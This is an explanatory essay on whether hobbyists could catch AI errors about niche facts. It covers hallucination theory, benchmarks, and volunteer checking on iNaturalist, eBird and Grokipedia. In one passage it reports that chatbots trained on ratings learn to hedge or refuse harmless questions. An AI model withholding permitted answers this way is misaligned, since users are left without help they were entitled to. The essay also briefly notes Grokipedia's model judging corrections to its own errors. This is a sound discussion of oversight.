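# Using hobbyists' knowledge to find AI errors on niche subjects

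## What the idea is and what it would have to do

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer questions on almost any subject, but they still produce confident falsehoods about obscure ones. No company can employ a specialist for every small subject its users ask about. Collectors, birdwatchers, local historians and speakers of invented languages have specialist knowledge of many of these subjects. Whether anyone could organise that knowledge into a dependable check on AI errors is an open question, and largely a practical one, because a collector can correct a wrong answer only after seeing it.

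In a hypothetical case, someone inherits a 35 mm camera from a small maker that produced a few thousand in the 1950s, and asks a chatbot which lenses fit. The chatbot answers that the camera takes the 39 mm screw mount that Leica made common. The guess is sensible because many cameras of that decade took that mount, but this one has a bayonet mount of the maker's own design. The owner orders a lens, finds it does not fit, and perhaps blames the seller. A few dozen collectors in the world would have recognized the mistake at once, but none of them saw the chatbot's answer.

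The statement about the mount is a *long-tail claim*: a factual claim about something people rarely write about, so that it appears rarely in a model's training data and few people can check it. The term comes from statistics. A graph of how often each fact appears in web text has a tall head, for the small number that appear constantly, and a long, low tail, for the great majority that hardly ever appear. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of research on the problem, places rare entities, niche expertise, thinly documented history and languages with little written material in the tail, and notes that researchers have not agreed on a single definition. Subjects with little written about them usually also have few people who can check claims, but not always. Amharic is a long-tail language for a model, yet tens of millions of people speak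 it. The camera is a harder case because both the text about it and the people who can check it are scarce.

The chatbot's answer is also a *hallucination*, a false statement that a model presents as fact. Some writers use the word only for details that the model made up. Bill Adair, the journalist who created the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in the article about him on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with its Grok model. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), he counted only seven of them as hallucinations, because Grok seemed to have invented a detail only in those seven. The wider definition is more useful here because the camera's owner has the wrong lens whether the model invented the mount or took it from a different camera.

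*Abstention*, when a model says it does not know instead of guessing, would have saved the owner some money. People ask for this. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote about how an AI should behave, in a survey called PRISM. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and one respondent wrote that if the AI has no answer, "don't make one up, just tell me that you don't know". Abstention would remove the false answer, but the owner would still not know which lens to buy. An *enthusiast*, a person who knows a narrow subject deeply but has no pay or credentials for it, could tell them.

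### Hayek's argument

The case for asking such people has a famous precedent in economics, Hayek's argument against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek wrote that the relevant information about an economy exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the heads of separate people. If one mind held all of it, deciding what to produce would be a matter of pure logic.

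Hayek granted that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules, but he argued that it would lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples of people with such knowledge are the shipper who earns a living by filling half-empty tramp steamers, the estate agent who knows of temporary opportunities, and the arbitrageur who profits from local differences in price. These people could not simply send their knowledge to the centre as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together items that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences. Hayek concluded that decisions must rest with the "man on the spot", who needs only a little information from elsewhere, which prices supply. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users all over the world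 economise on it without learning why.

The same argument applies to AI models. A model's developer has gathered an enormous amount of text, but text holds only what people wrote down, and training gives most weight to what they wrote down often. A collector who learnt about the bayonet by handling the camera may have mentioned it in one forum post, or never. Hiring experts does not obviously help, because, as Hayek remarked, relying on them is "merely shifting the difficulty to the problem of selecting the experts". The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that brings public input into AI development, reasons similarly about knowledge of where AI systems succeed and fail. It writes in *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*, "The latent knowledge exists, we just need to get to it."

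That claim depends heavily on the word "just", and Hayek's essay supports its account of the problem better than its proposed solution. He wrote that the problem could not be solved by having people on the spot report to a central board, and a scheme in which collectors send corrections to an AI company looks rather like that. In the scheme's defence, facts about a camera are far easier to send to a central body than news of business opportunities. Hayek's traders knew things that were true for a week, such as which steamer was half-empty, whereas the camera's lens mount has not changed in seventy years. Somebody who writes it down once, with a photograph, has conveyed all that anyone needs.

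The analogy is weaker on motive. Hayek's arbitrageur acts on what he knows because he profits from it, and his trades move the price as a by-product. The collector gains nothing by correcting a chatbot. Hayek therefore gives good reason to think that hobbyists have the knowledge, but he doesn't explain how to get them to share it.

### Four steps from error to correction

Any such mechanism has to get four things done:

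1. Someone notices that the claim is false.
2. That person makes a *report*, a statement that a particular claim is wrong, ideally with a source.
3. Some process judges the report and reaches a *verdict*, a decision on the claim that combines several people's judgements.
4. The model changes, or the sources it draws on do.

Losses compound from step to step. Suppose, for illustration, that someone recognises half of all errors, half of those are reported, half of the reports lead to a correct verdict, and half of the correct verdicts reach the model. Then one error in sixteen is corrected. A system's *coverage* is the share of false claims that receive any verdict, and it can be very poor even when the verdicts are very accurate.

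Someone who knows a subject well can sometimes spot an AI's errors easily. In the PRISM conversations, for example, an expert on Italian comics caught a chatbot hallucinating. The researchers who fact-checked a sample of 50 of those conversations didn't have that kind of knowledge. They allowed themselves up to half an hour per claim, and if they found no reputable source in that time, they recorded the claim as probably unsubstantiated, so even a long check could leave them unsure whether it was false.

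Yet experts do not always spot errors. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes specialists examining a system that answers scholarly questions. When asked about "BVI noise", the system expanded the letters as "Boundary Value Problem" and built a consistent explanation on that mistake. The letters stand for blade vortex interaction, a source of noise in helicopter rotors. A specialist caught the error, but an outsider might well have believed the explanation. The same specialists rarely caught false details in citations, and did so only by chance, as when one of them noticed errors in their own name. After the researchers gave them a list of error types to look for, particular kinds of hallucination were among the errors they found most often. An enthusiast chatting idly about cameras is presumably closer to the specialists before they had the list.

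To report an error, the collector needs somewhere to send the report and evidence to support it. The knowledge that makes enthusiasts valuable is hard to document. If a good reference book gave the camera's lens mount, a model with a search tool might have found it, so the collector's evidence may be the camera itself.

Judging reports can be hard even for people who know the subject intimately. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked two experienced speakers of Lojban, a constructed language with a small community, to review 1,938 sentences of argument about Lojban grammar that OpenAI models from 2023 had written. One reviewer had worked with the language since 2009 and had chaired the committee that defines it; the other had four years in the community. Both marked 1,102 of the sentences as flawed, though this is a poor guide to how often a model errs unprompted,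 since the researchers had told the models to argue for the wrong answer half the time. On another 308 sentences, about 16% of the total, only one reviewer saw a problem. The less senior reviewer also objected to 18 of the 48 underlying questions because neither of the available answers seemed grammatical to them. Lojban speakers turned out to disagree about the rule in question, and in a small field there may be no one with the authority to settle such a dispute.

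A sound verdict can still fail to reach the model. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, and multiple models gave misinformation both before and after it had published articles on those claims. A collector's correction on a camera forum is much less likely to reach a model than an article from Full Fact, a well-known site that covers the news.

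### Finding the person who knows

In AI safety research, *scalable oversight* is the problem of checking more AI output, or harder output, than a few people can check directly. Most proposed methods assume that the judge knows less than the model. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a less capable judge, human or machine. As Recchia and colleagues explain, the hope is that finding the flaw in a false statement is often easier than directly verifying a true one. This would give the debater arguing for the truth an advantage, and the judge could follow the argument to the right answer without being able to produce it.

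Debate may work for a proof or a long chain of reasoning, where everyone can see what they need to refute an error. It does not help much with this camera's lens mount, which can't be worked out from general principles. If two copies of a model argue for the screw mount and the bayonet, and neither has seen a reliable statement about the camera, the judge can only choose the more plausible argument, which would probably favour the screw mount. Debate becomes useful again if one of them can search the web and find the forum post, but then the essential knowledge has come from the collector who wrote it.

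With long-tail claims, someone already knows the answer, and the difficulty is finding that person. This resembles sandwiching, an experimental design in which researchers test oversight methods on a model that outperforms unassisted people but not experts. In such a study, the researchers recruit the experts at the start. Recchia and colleagues, for example, needed two Lojban speakers and found two very good ones. But a chatbot's users ask about thousands of subjects as niche as Lojban, and nobody knows in advance which of them the model will get wrong.

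Asking enthusiasts still shares a problem with debate, because the judge knows less than the person making the claim. Whoever receives the collector's report probably knows nothing about the camera, and has to tell a real collector from a confident person who is mistaken. Asking enthusiasts changes the question from "is this claim true?" to "who is likely to know, and do they agree?" The second question is easier to answer if several knowledgeable people respond, but not much easier if only one does.

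### What exists already

As of December 2026, no known programme has hobbyists check chatbot answers at scale. Users can click a thumbs-down button, but that feedback goes to the company, and no community of enthusiasts sees it.

Grokipedia is the closest case. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) explains that people may suggest changes, but only Grok can make them. Readers could easily catch some of the errors. PolitiFact found that the entry on the Canadian singer Feist said her father died in May 2021 and cited a 2017 ranking of indie rock songs. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that for some months the median suggestion received a decision in about three minutes, and Grok accepted 76.5% of the factual ones. These figures do not show that the decisions were right, since the model that wrote the errors also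 decided which corrections to accept.

Around April 24, Grokipedia stopped deciding on suggested edits. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, and people were still sending in about 216 a week. Thirteen contributors had made 42.6% of all the human requests in the researchers' sample, and the most active had submitted more than 8,000 corrections. Grokipedia began accepting edits again at about the end of September. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, checked the pages of ten countries whose leadership had changed during the freeze and found that eight still listed the wrong head of government. People had reported many errors, but their reports made no difference for five months.

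Weval, a set of tools that specialists and civic groups use to write tests for AI models, resembles the idea less closely. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes one exercise before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, in which local groups tested models on practical civic questions and found that most gave generic, irrelevant answers. Weval also draws on scattered knowledge, but its contributors decide beforehand what to ask, so a camera collector would have to guess that the mount was worth a question.

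Most of the evidence therefore has to come from four systems that volunteers built, or keep going, for other purposes.

Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as a pilot on Twitter (now X), lets users write and rate notes that correct posts or add context to them. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar approaches (*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, 2026). A note appears on a post only after enough raters with differing perspectives agree that it is fair and accurate (DiResta, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, 2026).

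Wikipedia has 68 million articles in more than 300 languages, and almost a million people edit it each year. Anyone can change most articles, and other volunteers can see a bad change in the page's public history and undo it.

On iNaturalist, people upload photographs of wild plants, animals and fungi, and other users propose and confirm identifications. An observation can reach "research grade" once at least two people agree on the species and they make up more than two-thirds of those who have identified it.

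eBird, which the Cornell Lab of Ornithology runs, collects birdwatchers' lists of the species they found at a particular place and time. Automatic filters flag unlikely records, and volunteer reviewers with local knowledge follow them up, often by asking the observer for evidence.

iNaturalist and eBird resemble the camera case most closely, because skilled amateurs there settle narrow questions that few other people could answer. Community Notes offers a worked-out method for combining judgements, but mainly for posts that many people see and argue about. In all four the disputed item stays where others can find it, while a chatbot's answer normally appears to one person.

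## Why language models get obscure facts wrong

A chatbot begins as a *base model*, a program that learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. After each prediction, training slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the text that came next more likely. A fact in a single forum post produces one such adjustment, compared with ten thousand in the same direction for a fact on ten thousand web pages. Badhe and colleagues explain that adjustments from more common material often overwrite the effect of the single post.

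Training can also lead a model to give the usual answer instead of the true one. When a model has little information about a subject, it scores best by predicting whatever most often follows in similar sentences. Badhe and colleagues give the example of someone born in eighteenth-century France, whom a model may describe as a peasant because that is likely to be right. The chatbot that said the 1950s camera had a screw mount made the same kind of guess.

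Models also have more trouble with rare names. They process text in fragments, and the software that divides it keeps common English words whole but breaks unusual names into several pieces, which are harder to learn as a unit. When a model writes an answer, the usual procedure discards the least probable continuations before choosing among the rest. This can eliminate a correct but rare word, so the model may fail to produce a fact it has retained.

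### Facts that appear only once

Language models would still make some errors even if every training document were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved this for a simplified case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, using birthdays as their main example. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

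A birthday is an *arbitrary fact*. It follows no pattern, so knowing a thousand other people's birthdays does not help with the next one. Suppose the training text states a birthday 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. The *singleton rate*, or share of statements whose fact appears only once, is then 20%. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, this rate roughly equals the chance that the next birthday mentioned will be new to the text. If users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will concern a birthday that was not in the training text. A guess has one chance in 365 of being right, so the model will get about 20% of all the questions wrong. It may well reproduce the birthdays that appeared once, but their number matters only because it indicates how many others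 are missing.

The theorem itself subtracts some corrections from that figure. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, w is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A model is *calibrated* here if the statements it gives high probability make up the same share of its output as of the training text. With a singleton rate of 20%, a hundred million examples and perfect calibration, the error rate must be at least 18%. With one million examples, the minimum falls to 8%, so the result is informative mainly for very large collections of text. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum.

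In their proof, Kalai and colleagues use a language model to classify statements as true or false, counting a statement as true when the model gives it more than a certain probability. They show that the model's rate of false statements when it generates text must be at least about twice its rate of classification mistakes, minus some correction terms. For birthdays absent from the training text, this classification can do no better than chance.

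Several of the theorem's assumptions favour the model, including that the training text contains no errors and that there is only one way to write each fact. Real models also copy mistakes from their sources. The theorem also assumes that the model is calibrated, and a model that isn't can avoid the limit. For example, a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Training on text tends to make a base model more calibrated, but the later training that turns it into a chatbot may make it less so, which means 20% is not a minimum for the products people use. An earlier version of the theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version also needs an extra assumption about the probabilities of facts, without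 which it guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough.

The camera's lens mount is partly predictable because the screw mount was common. Guessing "screw mount" would be right far more often than the one time in 365 expected from guessing a birthday. This pattern reduces the total number of errors, but the remaining errors are about the exceptions, and an outsider has less reason to doubt those errors.

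### Why chatbots guess

Developers could teach a model to say "I don't know" when they turn it into a chatbot, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right still raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

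They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. A test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, then award one point for a right answer, subtract nine for a wrong one, and give zero for "I don't know". At 80% confidence, answering would lose a point on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so the model should abstain. At 95%, answering would gain half a point on average, so it should answer.

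Training can also make a model too cautious. Badhe and colleagues describe chatbots that learn from human ratings to hedge on obscure questions, or to refuse harmless ones, because a vague reply is safer than a wrong one. Such a chatbot may withhold facts it has learnt well.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

A model that gets a fact wrong may never have learnt it, or may have it stored in its weights but fail to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish these two causes in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. For their benchmark, WikiProfile, they took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. They put the questions to 13 models and collected more than four million graded responses.

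Researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia article up to the point where the answer appears. For example, the article on the band Oasis would break off just before the name of the club where they played their first gig. If the model could supply "the Boardwalk", it had stored the fact. They tested recall by taking the article away and asking four questions. Two were about where Oasis played their first gig, and two were about which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. A model passed only if it got each of the four right more than half the time.

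*Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the leading models it tested, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer at once, and 11–12% when they could reason at length first. In the models designed for such reasoning, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–15% of the facts they had not stored. Reasoning therefore seems to help mainly by retrieving facts the model has already stored.

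Rare facts did worse, and chiefly in recall. The researchers compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. For GPT-5 the results were:

| | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 90.7% | 98.4% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 52.9% | 77.8% |
| Stored facts recalled directly or after reasoning | 79.3% | 93.8% |

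GPT-5 also did worse when it had to name an article's subject from a detail than when it had to supply the detail, but this difference disappeared when it could pick the answer from a list. So a collector who asks "which cameras used this bayonet?" may get a worse answer than one who asks about the camera by name.

These results are encouraging for obscure facts that have a Wikipedia page, and less so for the rest. Developers are likely to include even Wikipedia's least-viewed pages in training, and Calderon and colleagues discarded any fact if a web search showed that its questions had several answers. A mount that one collector mentioned once on a forum is much more obscure. The result of Kalai and colleagues is a better guide to such cases, because it concerns facts that the model may never have seen. The difference will matter for model editing and retraining, because a missing fact may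 need a different repair from one that is hard to recall.

### How often models are wrong

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives a rough idea of how often models make false statements when they are free to abstain. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it in November 2025 with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models had no search or other tools, and their instructions were to answer only if confident. The benchmark has three measures:

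- *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- *Hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part.
- The *net score* is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and declining to answer costs nothing.

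The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than declined, out of those it did not get right. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81% on the other 61%, so it answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, was therefore about −10. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth, because only three of the 36 models scored above zero at the launch. The best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

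Progress since then has been fast. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the top score on the original version, 44, according to Artificial Analysis. In October the company replaced that version with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy to reveal differences between models. Most models score lower on the new version for that reason, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones.

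On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. Since the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, about 22% of its answers were wrong. It declined or only partly answered the remaining 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% right and only about 5% wrong, and gave no full answer to the other 36% or so. About one in four of Fable 5.1's definite answers were therefore wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Gemini 4 Carbon's. Enthusiasts would have fewer errors to correct in Gemini 4 Carbon's answers but more gaps to fill.

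Newer models do not always abstain more readily. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when unsure, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Artificial Analysis (2026) found, however, that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, against 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Developers now have some incentive to reduce guessing, because Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination 5% (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

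None of this measures hobbyists' subjects directly. Jackson and colleagues took their questions from authoritative publications in economically important fields and avoided trivia. Facts about old cameras or local history are probably harder for models to get right, because they are less well documented.

### Questions about things that do not exist

Testing models on truly obscure facts is difficult because researchers need to know the right answers. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented concepts. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names and terms to make 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Octave of Florian", and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any description of these concepts must be a hallucination. They tested 23 models, six of them on the whole set.

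The wording of the question made a large difference. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, wrongly accepted invented terms 6% of the time when asked whether they existed, but supplied meanings for them 42% of the time when asked what they meant. People seldom ask a chatbot whether something exists before asking about it, so ordinary questions are the riskier kind.

Invented concepts are useful here only if models treat them like rare real ones, and models seem to do so. Jung and Gonen compared how often eight models abstained on invented, rare and common concepts across different types of question. Abstention rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those for rare concepts and at 0.31 with those for common ones. Most of the models were small, so the size of the correlation may differ for the best current systems. Some of the models that abstained most on invented concepts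 also abstained more on real ones, so their high rates partly reflect a general tendency to abstain.

An abstention can still contain an error. One model's reply to a question about an invented "Delta Air train crash" described it as not a widely known incident, then gave details of a made-up collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017. Of 64 abstentions that the researchers checked by hand, 17% included some false or invented detail. The initial disclaimer might lead a reader to trust the rest of the reply too much.

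### What web search fixes

The tests above all measure models without web search, but the main commercial chatbots now often search before they answer. Search should help a lot with the facts in WikiProfile, since a model that cannot recall where Oasis first played can look it up. It also supplies news from after training ended. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with search often correctly declined to answer questions about invented concepts, probably because the search found nothing.

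For rare subjects that do exist, the search may return a few pages, but the model can still fill the gaps between them with guesses. Jung and Gonen add that searches in languages other than English may find too little, and that some hospitals and government bodies cannot let a model search at all, for privacy or security reasons. Jackson and colleagues note that a model must understand the context and abbreviations in a question to search efficiently. A system that misreads an abbreviation, as the scholarly one did with "BVI", could search for the wrong thing.

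A search also cannot find what nobody has put online. Badhe and colleagues describe a "forgotten past" of events that modern websites rarely mention, a problem that most affects communities whose records were digitized late. The camera's manual might exist only on paper. A few sellers may also have listed the camera with the wrong mount, perhaps copying one another. The search would then return several pages that support the error, and more searching would only make the chatbot more confident in it.

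None of these benchmarks measures how many errors of this sort remain after a search, so the number is hard to say. The errors are likely to be plausible, because the model guesses from what is usual; specific, because users ask for a date, a name or a lens; and rare, because models now answer most common questions correctly. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots without search for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles, each suitable for a computer scientist and each with a year. One chatbot placed the dissertation at Harvard and another at MIT. All three titles and years were wrong, but few readers, or even reviewers, would have had reason to check them.

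## How volunteers already catch machine errors in natural history, birding and Wikipedia

Volunteers on iNaturalist, eBird and Wikipedia already correct mistakes that software makes. On iNaturalist, an image model suggests names for the plants, animals and fungi in users' photographs. Birdwatchers use an app that identifies birds by their songs, and enter some of its identifications in eBird. Some Wikipedia contributors paste in text that a chatbot wrote. The mistakes often concern details as narrow as the lens mount of an obscure camera, and many of the volunteers who find them have no official standing in the subject.

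### Naming species on iNaturalist

When someone uploads a photograph to iNaturalist, the app can suggest a name for what it shows. By January 2026 the model behind these suggestions covered 112,613 species and broader groups, about twice as many as in 2022, according to iNaturalist's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026). The model learns from names that volunteers gave to earlier photographs, and staff add a species once it has about 60 observations and 100 photographs. Species with fewer records are missing from the model, so the best it can do for them is suggest a relative or a larger group. It will tend to propose something more common, as the chatbot did when it guessed a screw mount.

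The observer can accept the suggestion, type a different name or leave the record unnamed. Other users then see the photograph on a public page, usually with its date, location and any names already proposed. Anyone can add an identification, and an expert's counts for no more than a beginner's, as Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues explain in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data* (2026).

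Research grade requires more than two-thirds agreement. Two matching identifications are enough if nobody objects, and the observer's own counts as one of them. Suppose the observer accepts a wrong suggestion and one other person agrees. A third person who names the right species takes the record out of research grade, because two out of three is not more than two-thirds. But for the record to reach research grade under the right name, five people, including the third person, must support that name, unless the first two withdraw their identifications. In *Accuracy Experiment*, a discussion on iNaturalist's forum, one volunteer complains of having to call in one identifier after another to reach the threshold.

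The rule works only if the people who agree have checked the identification themselves. In 2024 a volunteer came across a record of a bracket fungus whose only identification was a species name that the software had suggested and a beginner had accepted. The volunteer thought nobody could verify more than the fungus's order, a group far broader than a species. If someone else had clicked "agree", the record would have looked as reliable as any other. Such cases are hard to spot afterwards because skilled identifiers also pick names from the software's list to save typing.

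In January 2022, 92% of iNaturalist's 2.5 million users had only uploaded observations and had never identified anything for anyone else. Campbell and colleagues (2023) found that the most active 1% of those who did identify things, about 2,000 people, had made 75% of the identifications. Most of these people were specialists.

Volunteers specialise by place as well as by species. Scott Loarie, iNaturalist's executive director, is happy to identify the smooth-handed ghost crab in eastern Australia, where it has two look-alikes, but not in Southeast Asia, where it has about six. Another volunteer, who identifies plants in and around New England, objected when iNaturalist sent them plants from Mexico and California, because they did not know the similar species there. To identify a species, someone has to know what else it could be, and the same is true of cameras. A collector who has handled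 only one model from the 1950s may not know that its maker changed the mount a year later.

Each week, iNaturalist exports eligible research-grade records to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, a database that scientists use, and updates any whose names have changed, so volunteers' corrections reach that database too. It also retrains its image model every month or two on data that includes those corrections. Chatbots have no comparable routine for corrections from hobbyists.

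### How often the agreed names are right

Since January 2024 iNaturalist has run experiments to measure the accuracy of its records. For the first, staff drew 1,000 records at random and asked 1,232 volunteers to identify some of them again. To qualify for a species or group, a volunteer had to have been the first to suggest that name on at least three records where other users later agreed. iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* reports that 887 of the volunteers took part and that each record received an average of four reviews.

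Just over half of the records, 534, were research grade. The reviewers judged 95% of these correct, 2% (13 records) incorrect and 3% uncertain. In eight of the incorrect records, the reviewers thought the organism was something else. In three, they thought the photograph could not support such an exact name, and in the other two the observer had combined photographs of different organisms.

This way of choosing reviewers finds people who know a subject without asking for credentials. It can choose wrongly, since, as Loarie pointed out, someone who labelled a thousand unknown insects "honey bee" might be right three times by luck. But it let iNaturalist find more than a thousand probable experts from its own records in about two weeks, and 72% of them did what the site asked. A chatbot company has no such record of which users have been right about cameras.

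The third experiment, in March 2024, used 10,000 records and more than 2,750 reviewers. iNaturalist (2024) again put the accuracy of research-grade records at 95%, but the larger sample also gave estimates for smaller groups. For common European fungi, accuracy was only 81%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 91%. The other 19% includes records that the reviewers could not settle, so not all of those records are definite errors.

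Common, easily recognised species such as mallards and monarch butterflies make up much of the data, and iNaturalist acknowledges that they have a large effect on the average. iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) reports that after four experiments and 12,464 research-grade records, there were still too few rare species for confident figures. By December 2025 the total had passed 18,600, and iNaturalist could estimate the accuracy for rare North American insects at 76%, based on 74 records, with a plausible range of 64% to 85%.

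In the December 2025 experiment, 91% of research-grade records were correct, 1% were incorrect and 8% were uncertain. iNaturalist thinks many of the uncertain records have the right name. It attributes most of the uncertainty to a lack of qualified reviewers, since it contacted about 1,000 fewer people than before. The fall from 95% to 91% is therefore weak evidence that the records have got worse, but it does show how quickly a check becomes less informative when fewer specialists take part.

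These experiments may overstate iNaturalist's accuracy, because the reviewers could see the names others had already proposed. Several participants wanted a blind test, since a reviewer who is unsure may go along with the existing name. One replied that taxonomists in museums also see the old labels when they re-examine a specimen. That is a fair defence of how the reviewers worked, but it does not remove the bias. The bias is probably largest for difficult species, where reviewers have the most reason to be unsure.

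Botany One's *The Wisdom of Green-Thumbed Crowds Brings Expertise to Western Australia* describes a separate check by Mesaglio and colleagues, in which 50 botanical experts reviewed more than 10,000 plant records from three national parks in Western Australia, in a region with many species that grow nowhere else. About 7,000 of the records already had a species name, and 92% of those names were correct. The figure was 97% for research-grade records and 88% for records still awaiting confirmation.

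Most of the mistakes were close to the truth. The recorded name had the right genus in 83% of them and the right family in 96%. Accuracy also varied by plant. Identifications of sundews, which Australians photograph often, were right 99% of the time, whereas 28.9% of those in the genus *Geleznowia* were wrong. Botanists recognised only one species of *Geleznowia* until a 2023 revision raised the number to seven, so anyone who knew the genus could name the species. An enthusiast who learnt the plant before the revision could now make a confident mistake, and so could a model whose training text mostly predates it.

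A few experts also used the amateurs' photographs to correct names they had given to pressed specimens. Pressing a plant can destroy features that are visible in the field.

The Australian results suggest that when two volunteers agree on which plant a photograph shows, they are usually right, even where the plants are hard to identify. The results are weaker evidence about claims without a photograph, and they don't show whether anyone would have checked such a claim.

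### Asking identifiers to check a language model

In December 2025 iNaturalist released a small demonstration in which it asks people to check text that a language model wrote, a task closer to the problem of chatbots. Experienced identifiers often explain their reasoning in comments, but other users have trouble finding those comments later. iNaturalist (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to condense comments from 28 prolific identifiers and four staff members into short tips on recognising species.

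These 32 people had written almost 1.27 million remarks. Staff removed the shortest remarks and those on records without a species name, then kept only species with at least 50 remarks from at least three people. That left 173 species, and the demonstration covers 150 of them. Even the identifiers who comment most had written enough about very few species, and the threshold excluded rare species, which beginners would have the most trouble finding help with elsewhere.

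Each tip links to the comments it came from, so a specialist who doubts a tip can check whether the model distorted a comment or the comment itself was wrong. Readers can vote on the tip and the comments separately, and staff consider the votes when they prepare the next version.

One weakness was that a tip could be true in its author's region but misleading as a general rule. A contributor who mostly identifies common garter snakes on the Californian coast had often mentioned their red heads, but the species looks quite different on the east coast. A reader from California might have approved the tip without noticing the problem.

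Some identifiers disliked the idea. One wrote that hearing about AI made them less motivated to identify things, and worried about endlessly correcting a program instead of talking to people. Scientific American reported that some users said they would delete their accounts when iNaturalist announced a grant from Google for this work in 2025. The organisation promised to drop the demonstration if it proved unhelpful or harmed the data. Because about 2,000 people do so much of the identifying, iNaturalist has good reason to keep them happy.

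### Merlin and the reviewers at eBird

Merlin Sound ID is a feature of a free phone app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, which also runs eBird. It turns sound into a spectrogram, a picture of how pitch and volume change over time, and names the birds it recognises while they are still singing. Since its launch in 2021, it has let many beginners identify birds they could not have identified by ear.

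In 2023 Brooke Goodman and staff at the Schoodic Institute compared the Merlin app with human surveyors in 144 paired counts, with a person and the app each recording the birds around the same spot. Goodman reports in *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in field-based point-count surveys* that the surveyors made 382 detections and Merlin made 222, so a person was 72% more likely to detect a bird that was there.

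The gap in correctness was smaller, with 92% of the surveyors' identifications and 86% of Merlin's being right. Merlin reported 12 species that were not present. It also correctly found four species that the surveyors missed, while the surveyors found eight that Merlin never identified correctly. When the researchers ran Merlin on two devices at once, the lists differed in 57% of the counts, perhaps because of the microphones or where the devices were. Goodman recommends using Merlin as a second observer, with a person to settle disagreements and check doubtful species.

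Goodman's surveyors stood where the birds were singing, but a volunteer eBird reviewer normally wasn't there. The reviewer sees a list entry with the date, the place and any notes or recordings the observer added.

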